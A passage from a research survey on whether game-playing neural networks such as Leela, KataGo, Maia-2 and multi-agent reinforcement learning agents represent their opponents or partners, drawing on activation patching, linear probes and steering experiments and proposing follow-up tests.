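| Best probe accuracy for the follow-up | 90% | 79% |
| Probability of winning, before the right first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Probability of winning, after it | 88.6% | 75.6% |

Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the single link in L12H12 from the follow-up to the first move had more effect than cutting all the head's other links. Sandmann and colleagues then tested the puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links.

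The last layers then favour safer moves. The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations so that the network put less weight on particular concepts from Stockfish's evaluation. Reducing the weight on limiting the opponent's threats produced the largest improvement. Doing so at layer 13 raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten ones.

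The opponent thus affects Leela's choice in a way that patching the reply's square would not reveal. Forgotten puzzles must also have an obvious reply, yet general caution about the opponent's threats outweighs a line in which that reply loses. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when a white pawn far from the attack made Leela less likely to give checkmate. Stockfish's concepts only roughly approximate what the network represents, but steering in 50 random directions did not produce comparable gains.

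The win probabilities in the table are relevant to the mirror account. The figures after the right move come from a separate run with the opponent to move, converted to the first player's side. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, such runs rate the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela prefers. The network therefore usually evaluates the right move as worse for the opponent once it is the opponent's turn, but its choice one move earlier does not reflect this. If the network fully reproduced that evaluation while choosing the first move, it should play the winning move more often. The look-ahead results don't establish whether the information is missing during that choice or present but overridden.

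Sandmann and colleagues group the follow-up's square with the squares of all later moves by both sides. They do not report a separate patching result for the reply.

### What the asymmetry means for each account

The board-only account can explain these results. In the knight puzzle, capturing on g6 is Black's only response, so a network that represents which moves are possible already represents the reply. Cruz's probes are weak evidence against this account because the replies they read had been selected for being obvious. A list of checks and captures might be enough to predict many of these replies.

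The simplest version of the mirror account predicts that the network stores the opponent's reply on the square where it lands, as it does with its own follow-up move, and that similar attention heads carry the information to the first move. The patching results are evidence against this version, but only for replies that are easy to find. A looser version could still be right, because the network might work out the reply in earlier layers, using the same mechanisms it uses for its own moves, and store only the reply's consequences on the follow-up's square.

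The policy head may also explain part of the difference. One of Sandmann and colleagues' examples closely resembles the knight puzzle. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives checkmate on h6. At layer 12 the policy gives 51.7% to moving the rook to h6 at once and 28.0% to the sacrifice, although the final output gives the sacrifice 87.6%. Black's rook move is already legal in the puzzle's starting position, so the network benefits from representing it on h6 as a candidate for the current turn, whereas White's capture can never be a candidate on Black's turn. Such an asymmetry would reflect the outputs that training rewards, and would not require the network to predict the opponent's moves differently from its own.

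Different treatment of the two sides does not support the separate-opponent account, because that account concerns what the network predicts, and Leela could store the opponent's move in another place or format without changing the prediction. The puzzles also could not have shown a difference in what Leela predicts. According to Cruz, they were limited to positions where Leela gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50% when it was the opponent's turn. The best reply is therefore also the one Leela would play itself, so both accounts predict that the network expects it.

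### A test with hard replies

The same database could supply puzzles with replies that are hard to find and decisive for the first move. A Lichess puzzle normally begins just after one player has made a mistake. If a researcher goes back one move, the mistake becomes a tempting first move and the puzzle's solution becomes the opponent's reply. The researcher can then apply the filters that Jenner and colleagues used on the player's moves to the reply, keeping puzzles where the small network gives it a probability of at most 10% and Leela, when playing that side, gives it at least 50%. The researcher should also check with an engine that a better first move was available.

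Suppose that in the knight puzzle Black had just taken a pawn on the other side of the board, overlooking the sacrifice on g6. The researcher goes back to Black's turn and runs Leela as Black. Taking the pawn loses to the knight move in the original position but is safe in the altered one, where something on h6 blocks the checkmate. The researcher keeps the example only if Leela distinguishes the two positions, for instance by giving the pawn capture a probability below 10% in the original and above 50% in the altered one.

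The next step is to copy the activations on g6 from the original run into the altered one. If Leela represents White's knight move there and uses it, taking the pawn should become less likely. Copying from the altered run into the original should make it more likely. Suppressing a good reply never makes a first move look worse, so the test counts increases in the first move's probability as well as decreases.

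The reply should land on a square that no other move in the line lands on and that differs from the altered square. The comparison with Leela's own follow-ups should use puzzles with the same arrangement of landing squares, since Cruz found that this arrangement strongly affects the results. The follow-ups in Jenner and colleagues' set already satisfy the 10% limit, so they would be about as hard as the new replies. The researcher should also patch another square that the knight could reach but where it would achieve nothing. If the board-only account is right, g6 will matter no more than that square, because the knight can reach either square in both positions.

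If hard replies produced as large an effect as hard follow-ups, the asymmetry would come from the choice of puzzles. If they produced no effect even though Leela avoided the mistakes, the network would either be using the reply in a form that patching single squares cannot detect, or identifying the danger without representing the reply at all. Patching several squares together, or patching a direction found by a probe for the reply, could help distinguish these two possibilities.

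The forgotten puzzles could distinguish between the mirror and separate-opponent accounts. Going back one move in a puzzle gives a position where Leela can make a mistake that allows the opponent a winning reply. In the opponent's place, Leela finds that reply in its intermediate layers, but its final policy prefers a quiet move. If Leela predicts replies with its final policy, it should predict the quiet move and make the mistake. If it avoids the mistake, and patching shows that the winning reply is the reason, it predicts a move that it would not play itself. This would refute a strict version of the mirror account, but it would not establish the separate-opponent account. Leela might use its intermediate layers to predict both sides' moves and apply the later layers' preference for quiet moves only to its own. Comparing the predicted replies with each layer's policy in the opponent's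 place would test that possibility.

### Records of past play

None of this work could have found a model of a particular opponent. Jenner and colleagues and Cruz used the version of Leela without position history, so its input for a given board is the same whether the opponent has played carefully or carelessly. Before removing the history, Jenner and colleagues tested the original network with blank, repeated and invented histories. In most cases its output hardly changed, but in some it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. These cases might be worth studying, though Cooke's forum experiment suggests that some have an ordinary tactical cause.

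Sandmann and colleagues used the original network and recovered the seven earlier positions from the games in which the puzzles arose, so the inputs include recent moves by real people. Those moves might reveal something about how well each person plays. But when patching, they gave each altered position the same history as the original. Because the opponent's past moves were the same in both runs, swapping activations between them could not isolate anything the network had learned from those moves.

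## What do networks built to model the other player show?

Patching may have missed the opponent's reply in Leela even if the network represents it. Researchers can test patching and probing on networks built with a model of the other player. If a method misses the model in one of these networks, its failure to find the opponent's reply in Leela is only weak evidence that Leela doesn't represent it. Such networks exist for grid games, trivia, Go and chess.

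### One policy for both players

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents for games in which neither player can see the other's goal. They designed their method, Self Other-Modeling, so that each agent uses its own policy to model the other player.

Each agent has one network f with parameters θ. On the agent's turn, the network takes the state of the game from the agent's position, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. It returns action probabilities π and an expected reward V:

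(π, V) = f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other; θ)

To predict the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the goals exchanged:

(π̃, Ṽ) = f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

The guess starts with equal weight on every possible goal. When the other player takes an action a, the agent measures how poorly it predicted that action and adjusts the guess to predict it better:

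z̃_other ← z̃_other − η · ∂(−log π̃(a)) / ∂z̃_other

The step size η is 0.1, and the agent normally makes ten such adjustments after each action. The parameters θ stay fixed until the end of the game, when the agent updates them from its reward.

Suppose the other player walks past an orange coin to pick up a cyan one. If the network would probably do this when its own goal was cyan, but rarely when its goal was orange, the adjustment moves its guess about the other player's goal towards cyan.

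Raileanu and colleagues tested Self Other-Modeling on three tasks. In one, the coin game, two agents share a grid with coins of three colours, and each agent has one colour as its goal. Both gain reward for coins of either goal colour and lose reward for coins of the third. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the penalised colour. Three types of agent without the method collected the two equally often, although two of these types predicted their partner's actions with about 50% accuracy. An agent can therefore predict many of another player's actions without learning that player's goal.

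In the competitive recipe game, each agent needs three items, but there are only enough for one agent to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80% of games against the other types, which won 15 to 20%. It lost by a large margin to an agent that received the opponent's true goal as input.

In the door game, one agent has to stand on a switch to keep a door open while the other walks through to its goal. Self Other-Modeling did best again, but by a smaller margin. An agent's own policy is a useful model of its partner only after the agent has learned both roles, which takes time. AlphaZero does not have this problem because it plays both sides from the start.

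Across the three games, the agents identified the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the episode. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct guesses came within the first five steps.

The mirror and separate-opponent accounts can both be true of the same agent. This agent predicts the other player's actions with its own policy, as in the mirror account, but it guesses the other player's goal by watching them play, because swapping roles alone would not reveal it. A chess network could likewise predict replies with the machinery it uses for its own moves while also keeping an estimate of the opponent's strength.

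### A second network for the opponent

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the opponent its own network. One network processes the state of the game, and another processes a summary of the opponent's past behaviour. In the simpler version, later layers combine the outputs of both to estimate the value Q of each action. In the other version, several "experts" estimate these values from the state, and the opponent network decides how much weight w each expert receives:

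Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a)

Each expert can then specialise in one type of opponent. The basic versions learn only from the reward, so nothing directly trains the opponent network to predict what the opponent will do.

He and colleagues first tested the design on a simple soccer game against a rule-based player that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. The opponent network received facts such as how often this player had approached the agent or stood still. The table shows average rewards, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

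| Agent | Against attackers | Against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Trained against both, combined outputs | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| Trained against both, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The opponent network helped only against attackers. Against defenders, the agent without one did slightly better.

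The trivia game was quiz bowl, in which players can interrupt a question when they think they know the answer. They earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 5 for a wrong one. He et al. used records of people playing, and gave the opponent network each person's error rate, number of questions answered and average answering time. The weighted experts averaged 1.29 points, the combined version 1.04, and an agent without an opponent network 0.95. The difference was largest against people who usually waited until at least three quarters of the question had appeared. Against them, the experts scored 0.56 and the combined version 0.81, while the agent without an opponent network scored −1.01 because it often answered too early and incorrectly.

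These results show that the agents used information about their opponents, but not that they predicted the opponents' choices. An agent could learn to wait whenever its opponent usually answers late, without estimating when the opponent will answer the current question. He et al. also trained some agents to predict the opponent's behaviour directly. In quiz bowl, this raised the combined version's score from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the weighted experts' score from 1.29 to 1.00. A probe of a separate opponent network therefore won't necessarily find the opponent's next action.

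### KataGo's prediction of the reply

KataGo is a Go program with the same basic design as AlphaZero. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added a second output to its policy head, which predicts the opponent's reply on the next turn. This adds a term to the loss:

−0.15 · Σ π_opp(m) log π̂_opp(m)

The sum runs over all moves m, π̂_opp is the network's prediction, and π_opp is the set of move probabilities that the search produces on the following turn. KataGo trains the network to make this prediction so that it has more to learn from each position, and never uses the prediction to choose a move.

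Wu measured the benefit of this output by training a version without it. After about two days, that version had an Elo rating of 1255, compared with 1329 for the full program, so the full program should score about 60% against it. The version without the output needed about 1.3 times as much training to reach the same rating. The output helped more later in training than at the start.

In self-play, the reply that KataGo learns to predict is its own choice from the other side of the board, since both sides use the same network. If P(a | s) is the probability that it plays move a in position s, the prediction that minimises the added loss is

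π̂_opp(m | s) = Σ P(a | s) · π(m | s, a)

where the sum runs over its possible moves a, and π(m | s, a) is the probability its search gives to reply m after a. Suppose KataGo plays one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Its search gives a certain reply a probability of 0.9 after the first move and 0.1 after the second. The best prediction for that reply is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Every number in this calculation comes from KataGo's own choices.

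KataGo is trained to predict the opponent's reply, so the board-only account is false for it. But even a perfect prediction would not favour the separate-opponent account, because KataGo's own policy with the roles exchanged gives the same answer. Wu took the idea of predicting the reply from Darkforest, a Go program that learned from recorded games. In those games the reply came from another player, so Darkforest's reply prediction could have learned habits that the predicting player did not share.

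KataGo could help explain why patching the square of the opponent's reply had no effect on Leela's first move. KataGo has one policy output for its own move and another for the opponent's reply. Both are weighted sums of the same activations, so a linear probe on those activations must be able to find the reply. A researcher could repeat Jenner and colleagues' patching experiment on KataGo. If patching the point of the reply did not affect the first move there either, the Leela result would be weak evidence about whether Leela represents the reply. A second KataGo network trained without the reply output would show how well a probe can find the reply when the network is not trained to predict it.

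### Chess networks that receive the opponent's rating

The Maia networks predict the moves that people play, including their mistakes. The original version used separate networks for players of different strengths and ignored the opponent's strength. Maia-2, which Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Maia-2*, is a single network that receives the ratings of both players. It learns a vector for each rating category, joins the mover's vector e_own to the opponent's vector e_opp, and adds the result to the queries of its attention heads:

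Q* = Q + (e_own, e_opp) W

The queries determine which features of the position each attention head uses, so the network can process the same board differently for different pairs of players. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games, oversampling games between players of unequal skill.

Changing the rating of the player to move, while keeping the position and the opponent's rating the same, altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions. Changing only the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%, so Maia-2 uses information about the opponent that is not on the board.

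This does not show that Maia-2 predicts the opponent's reply. People may simply play more cautiously against strong opponents, and Maia-2 may have learned that habit. The opponent's rating could also indicate how strong the mover is, because Maia-2 puts all players above 2000 into one category, and a player in that category who faces another strong player is probably stronger than one who faces a beginner. A better test would use positions where one move sets a trap that weak players often fall into. If lowering the opponent's rating made that move more likely there, but not on similar boards without a trap, this would be evidence that the network predicts the mistake.

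Maia-3, the network for predicting human moves in Monroe and colleagues' study, receives both ratings at every square. It represents a rating k as a mixture of a "weak" and a "strong" vector:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Maia-3 encodes a rating of 1500 as 70% weak and 30% strong. Monroe and colleagues report how accurately it predicts moves for different pairs of ratings, but not how often its prediction changes when only the opponent's rating changes. They also labelled the first 20 sparse features from each of two layers. Many of the labels refer to enemy pieces, such as a king in danger of mate on its back rank, but none refers to either player's strength.

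### What a skill setting changes inside the network

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens inside Maia-2 when its ratings change. The study used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Linear probes read 172 chess concepts with an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly varied with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at others.

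Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, using the best move as the target. On new positions, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations therefore still contained the information needed for the better move when Maia-2 predicted the blunder. The original network may still adjust for skill before the final layer, since the ratings enter earlier.

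If Maia-2 represents a weak opponent the way it represents a weak mover, it would still encode all of that opponent's threats, and the opponent's rating would affect only the choice among them. A probe for threats would then give the same result for weak and strong opponents, so a researcher looking for a model of the opponent would need to probe for the expected reply instead. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings equal, so their results cannot separate the effect of the opponent's rating from that of the mover's.

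The September 2026 study *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* tested which parts of Maia-3 matter at different skill settings. Its author, David Litman, removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the network's raw score for a given move. The average depth of the heads' influence on that move is

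Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

with the sums running over all heads. For moves that fork the king and queen, this average moved deeper by 0.52 layers for rooks and pawns, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. It rose at every one of the 18 steps between ratings, for all four pieces. Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so greater confidence in a move cannot explain the shift.

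For knight forks, the effect of an early head stayed roughly constant, while the effects of two later heads grew four- to eightfold. A probe for a strong opponent's reply might therefore work best in a different layer from one for a weak opponent's reply. It is unclear from the study whether its single skill setting changed one player's rating or both. Repeating the experiment with only the opponent's rating changed, and measuring the effect on moves that prevent a fork, could show whether Maia-3 uses the same later heads to anticipate a strong opponent's forks.

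Another of Litman's experiments shows that such results can mislead. In a smaller Maia-3 network, removing one head sharply lowered the scores of knight forks, so the head looked like a fork detector. However, *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) reports that removing it hardly affected the scores of pawn forks. The head turned out to favour knight moves that create real threats and to suppress pointless ones. Tests of a head that seems to detect the opponent's replies would need similar controls, such as replies by other pieces and moves that the opponent could make but would not choose.

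### Which tests should succeed on each design

The table gives the results a working method should produce, based on how each network operates. The columns cover reading the other player's next choice with a probe, swapping the roles inside the network, and changing the opponent while keeping the board the same.

| Design | Reading the next choice | Exchanging the roles | Changing the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
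| Self Other-Modeling | Positive in the run that predicts the other player | Positive | Positive once the guesses at the goal differ |
| He and colleagues' opponent network | Positive only if trained to predict actions | Negative | Positive |
| KataGo | Positive near the output | Open, though the predicted reply should match its own policy | Negative |
| Maia-2 and Maia-3 | Open | Open | Positive for the mover's choice in Maia-2, open for the reply |

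A Self Other-Modeling agent chooses its own action in one run of its network and predicts the other player's action in a separate run with the same parameters. It should therefore pass the role exchange without any fitted conversion, but a probe on the first run might not find the prediction. Because AlphaZero's network evaluates each position in a single run, the Self Other-Modeling agent is a good check on the role exchange but a poor one on whether a probe can find both players' choices in the same run.

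The soccer agent built by He and colleagues should fail the exchange test, because it never plays the rule-based opponent's part and a different network processes that opponent's behaviour. If a fitted conversion still seemed to recover the opponent's choices on new positions, the conversion would probably be too flexible, or the choices too easy to predict from the board.

The original papers on Self Other-Modeling, the opponent network and KataGo report none of these tests on activations, though later studies may have run them. Raileanu and colleagues compared the agents' guesses with the true goals, but they didn't need a probe because the design stores those guesses explicitly.

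The existing studies of Maia-2 each did half of the necessary experiment. Tang and colleagues changed only the opponent's rating but measured just the predicted move, while Jiao and colleagues probed the activations but changed both ratings together. A researcher could combine the two by training a probe to predict the opponent's reply and then lowering only the opponent's rating. If Maia-2 predicts opponents by exchanging the roles, the probe's prediction should shift towards the mistakes that Maia-2 predicts when it is the opponent's turn and the ratings are swapped. A shift towards different mistakes would mean that Maia-2 predicts opponents in some other way.

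## When do agents come to represent other players without being built to?

Unlike Maia-2 and KataGo, AlphaZero and Leela could learn a separate model of the opponent only by being trained to play well. Agents in other games have learned facts about other players this way, and one experiment compared how much they learned under different training conditions.

### Cooking with fast and slow partners

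*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, uses Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup together in a small kitchen. One job is to put ingredients in the pot, and the other is to serve the soup. A learner trained alongside partners with fixed skills. During training, each partner had to wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions. The wait was set separately for each job, so a partner could be quick with ingredients but slow at serving. The learner never received these numbers.

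The learner's network is recurrent and carries a memory of 128 numbers from one step to the next. It earned reward for each soup delivered and, early in training, for steps towards making one. Nothing in the network or the reward referred to the partner's skills. But the learner could decide at every step which job its partner should do, and to choose well it had to find out which job the partner did faster.

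With unfamiliar partners, this learner outperformed both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving each partner the job that partner did faster.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then recorded the learner's memory in games with 46 partners and trained linear probes to read each partner's speed at each job. They did the same for the agent trained with one partner, and for an agent that had trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose for all three agents as the game went on. It was highest for the learner, which had trained with many partners and could choose their jobs, lower for the agent trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent that could not choose jobs. They plot the accuracies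 without giving exact figures.

Meeting varied partners was therefore not enough. The agent without control met as many kinds of partner as the learner, yet its memory revealed less about them than the memory of an agent trained with only one. The learner's speed also mattered. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learner faster, it settled on a way of playing that did not depend on the partner.

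### What the probes may have read

These results suggest that agents learn about a partner when they can use the information, but the probes could have succeeded for other reasons. A learner that knows its partner is quick with ingredients will mostly assign it to handle them. If the learner's memory records these assignments, a probe can predict the partner's speed from the learner's own decisions. The learner must still have worked out which job suited the partner, but it need not hold a separate estimate of the partner's speeds. A researcher could check this by imposing the same sequence of jobs in every game and retraining the probes.

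The agent trained with one partner had no reason to tell partners apart, but probes could still decode some information about a partner's speed from its memory. Any memory of recent events in the kitchen will differ between a quick partner and a slow one, so part of each probe's accuracy may be a by-product of remembering the game. Probes trained on random numbers do not measure this.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) made a more demanding comparison, between probes on a language model's activations and a linear predictor trained on the record of the game. The predictor was almost as good as the probes at predicting the opponent's strategy, because the frequency of past choices is easy to compute from the record. But it did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type, while the probes did much better. In Overcooked, the equivalent would be a predictor that receives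 the partner's past movements.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also did not test whether changing the learner's memory would make it assign different jobs. They suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts a game with the memory from an earlier game with the same partner.

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small gridworld experiment in which two agents each have a private goal at the end of one of three corridors. A probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor no better than chance at the start, but by the fifth step its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had risen from 0.344 to 0.903. Adding the probe's direction to the memory slightly changed the agent's next action but had no lasting effect on its behaviour. The two agents shared one network, and the post warns that the readable intent may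 come from the shared parameters instead of from watching the partner. AlphaZero also uses the same parameters for both players, so a similar result in chess could fit the mirror account.

### A new partner halfway, and a partner out of sight

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner during the game. In training, half the games included a change at an unpredictable time. In the tests, the first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and a partner with the opposite skills replaced it after 300 of 600 steps.

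Soup production fell and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The learner mostly assigned its partner to ingredients before the change and to serving afterwards. On a two-dimensional map, its memory states also moved from the region typical of games with the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second. The learner was therefore not just keeping a first impression. However, the map has the same weakness as the probes, because the assignments changed at the same time.

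In a third experiment, the learner received only its own position, its direction and what it was holding, so it could not see the kitchen or its partner. The partner only prepared ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it acted at random. With six new partners, learners that had trained with varied partners produced an average of 9.43 soups per game. Learners trained with one partner produced 5.8, and those without memory produced 1.08.

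Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as evidence that blind agents model their partners too, but these figures measure only behaviour. A blind agent could follow a simple rule, such as fetching ingredients itself whenever it finds no soup ready. That rule would work with both good and bad partners, and the agent wouldn't need to estimate their competence.

### Reading another agent's target from one observation

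An earlier study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), found information about other agents in networks with no memory. The researchers trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. All three earned more reward when every landmark had an agent close to it, and lost reward for collisions. Each agent saw its own speed and position, the landmarks, and the positions of the other two agents.

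The probes had to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of a 25-step episode. In the longer version of the study, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), probes on the first hidden layer were right 55 to 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes on the raw observations performed close to chance, and those on the second hidden layer were less accurate than those on the first.

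The network had made the other agents' targets easier to read, but it may have done so just by computing distances. An agent usually goes to a landmark near it, and a linear probe cannot work out from raw coordinates which landmark is nearest. The probes beat chance even at the first step, before the agents had done anything that could reveal a plan. As with possible captures in chess, geometry may explain much of the result. The longer version also points out that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will stay free, not where each of the others will go.

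For these probes, Matiisen and colleagues had to shuffle the order in which each agent received the others' positions, because otherwise the agents developed favourite landmarks and a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. To test how agents with favourite landmarks coped with unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues paired each one with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The table shows one training run.

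| Agent | How often it took its favourite landmark | Team success with only its favourite free | Team success with only its least favourite free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 2% |

With their usual partners, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. The failures in the last column suggest that the agents had learned a fixed division of labour. Agent 3 could go to the third landmark without watching the others, because they almost never went there.

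Shuffling reduced the drop in success when agents played with scripted partners. Over five training runs, ordinary agents succeeded in 55.2% of episodes with their usual partners and 31.0% with scripted ones, while shuffled agents succeeded in 43.0% and 40.4%. Matiisen and colleagues also tried one network shared by all three agents, the version closest to self-play. It succeeded in 32.8% of episodes with copies of itself and 38.0% with scripted partners. They did not report probes for this version, so it is unclear whether sharing a network changed what the network represented about the other agents.

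### Flags, teammates and opponents

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) looked for facts about both teammates and opponents in the same networks. DeepMind trained the agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, where teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Each agent saw only the screen image from its own position, so it often could not see the other players. The agents had recurrent networks and trained in a population of 30, with changing teammates and opponents.

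The probes covered 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, each asked about five moments from the recent past to the near future, such as whether the agent has the flag, whether it saw its teammate recently and whether it will soon be in the opponents' base. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probes scored 91%, compared with 70% for probes of an agent trained through self-play. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random situation where the answer is yes above a random one where it is no, so guessing gives 50%.

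Some single neurons also tracked other players. One was active only when the agent's teammate held a flag, and another when an opponent held the agent's own flag. After 45,000 games, the information about the teammate was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. During training, the agent learned about its own base first, then the opponents' base, and later its teammate.

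The varied population may not explain the difference from self-play, because the agent from the population also had a more elaborate memory and a reward system that evolved during training. Jaderberg and colleagues trained an intermediate agent that added only the population, but they compared it on playing strength, not on the probes.

The results from probes and neurons mostly concern situations, such as where a player is or who holds a flag, and do not show that an agent told opponents apart by their habits. In *Capture the Flag*, a summary of the journal version, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) stress that the agents could play with and against any others. That ability could come from a style of play that works against everyone. Two professional game testers learned to beat a pair of these agents consistently on one fixed map by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding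 them. The agents apparently did not find a way to counter those opponents, although the testers won only 25% of the time on maps that changed every game.

### Recognising an opponent's strategy

The clearest competitive example comes from matching pennies. Each player picks heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player can win half the time against anyone by choosing at random, but can win more often against a predictable opponent by anticipating its choices.

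In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (2022), Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network against 310 scripted strategies of three types. Some repeated a fixed pattern, some reacted to recent choices and results, and some searched for biases in the network's choices. The opponent changed every 150 rounds. The network received only its own last choice and whether it had won, not the opponent's identity.

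A linear probe on the network's memory identified the type of opponent with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. The same probe still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents. Judging by its results, the network also adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds.

Ostrow and colleagues then changed the part of the memory that the probe read:

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − W s)

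Here s is the memory, W contains the probe's directions, and ĉ is the reading typical of a different opponent. The change leaves the rest of the memory as it was. The directions in W were at right angles to the direction that directly determines the network's choice, so the change could affect play only indirectly. The network's win rate fell to the level of random play, so it used this information or something closely tied to it. Any disturbance could make the network play worse, so the evidence would be stronger if the network started playing the strategy that beats the substituted opponent.

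The network also did well against 193 strategies of types it had never encountered. For 129 of them, its memory state was close to the one it had learned for a familiar strategy. For 42, its memory state matched neither a familiar strategy nor a familiar type.

The separate-opponent account requires information about an opponent's strategy, but the network may have this information without representing a player at all. One of the unfamiliar "opponents" was a pair of slot machines whose chances of paying out stayed fixed for 50 to 75 rounds and then changed. The network received the same kind of input from them as from the other opponents, and adapted to them too. Its memory may record which pattern of choices is currently winning, whatever produces that pattern.

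*IRumAI* (2026) trained an agent to play Indian rummy, in which players cannot see each other's hands. A probe listed the 13 cards the opponent was most likely to hold. The list included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, 9.9 percentage points more than a baseline that only ruled out cards the agent had already seen. The extra information probably came from the cards the opponent had picked up or discarded.

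Agents do not come to represent other players in every game with hidden cards. In *SkyNet* (2026), probes on an ordinary agent could not predict the total of the opponent's face-down cards any better than always guessing the average. Adding extra outputs during training raised the share of variation explained to only 16.8%. Probes can fail to find hidden information even when it is valuable, perhaps because the opponent's play reveals too little about it.

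### When predicting an opponent pays

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) measures how much an agent gains from a model of its opponent by adding one to the agent. Probes cannot show this. Two players compete for food on a grid where fog hides everything beyond a certain distance. A separate network watches the opponent and predicts where it is heading, and the agent receives the prediction as a map. Because the model is built in, the experiment shows when the information is useful, but not whether an agent would learn to model its opponent unaided.

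The agents trained against a greedy opponent that went for the nearest food. In the tests, they also faced a simple opponent that picked food at random, and a tracker that could see through the fog and tried to take the food nearest the agent. The table shows how many more of the map's seven pieces of food the agent with predictions collected than one without them. "Blanked" means that Petran and Edelkamp replaced the map of predictions with zeros after training.

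| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, blanked | Thin fog | Thin fog, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predictions helped against the two opponents looking for food but hardly at all against the tracker. The tracker's target depends on where the agent is, which the agent already knows, so Petran and Edelkamp call predicting it "redundant with self-knowledge". On a second map, where food was close together, predictions also made little difference once both agents had trained successfully. Losing one piece there matters little because another is nearby.

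These differences are averages over three training runs, and some vary a lot between runs. Blanking the map also gives the agent an input that never appeared in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

In a harder training setting, the agent with predictions beat the other agent that played the greedy opponent by a larger margin, 1.50 pieces in thin fog. It kept 0.84 of this advantage after its predictions were blanked. Much of the benefit in this setting came from more stable training rather than from using predictions during play. Better results are therefore weak evidence that an agent is using a model of its opponent.

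In early trials, the predicting network started untrained, so its first maps were noise and the agent learned to ignore them. It kept ignoring them even after they improved. An agent may therefore not use information about its opponent if that information becomes reliable too late in training.

### The same conditions in chess self-play

The value of knowing another player's traits can be written as

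gain = E[max V(π, z)] − max E[V(π, z)]

where z stands for the other player's traits, V(π, z) for the average result of playing in manner π against or alongside such a player, and E for the average over all the players the agent may meet. In the first term, the agent chooses the best π for each z. In the second, it has to choose one π for everybody.

Suppose half of all cooking partners are faster with ingredients and half are faster at serving. A team makes 10 soups if the partner does its faster job and 4 if it does the other. An agent that always assigns the same job averages 7 soups, while one that can distinguish the two kinds of partner makes 10, a gain of 3. The gain is zero if all partners are alike, or if the agent is fast enough to make 10 soups whatever its partner does. If the agent cannot assign jobs, the gain is probably small, since it can adapt only its own work.

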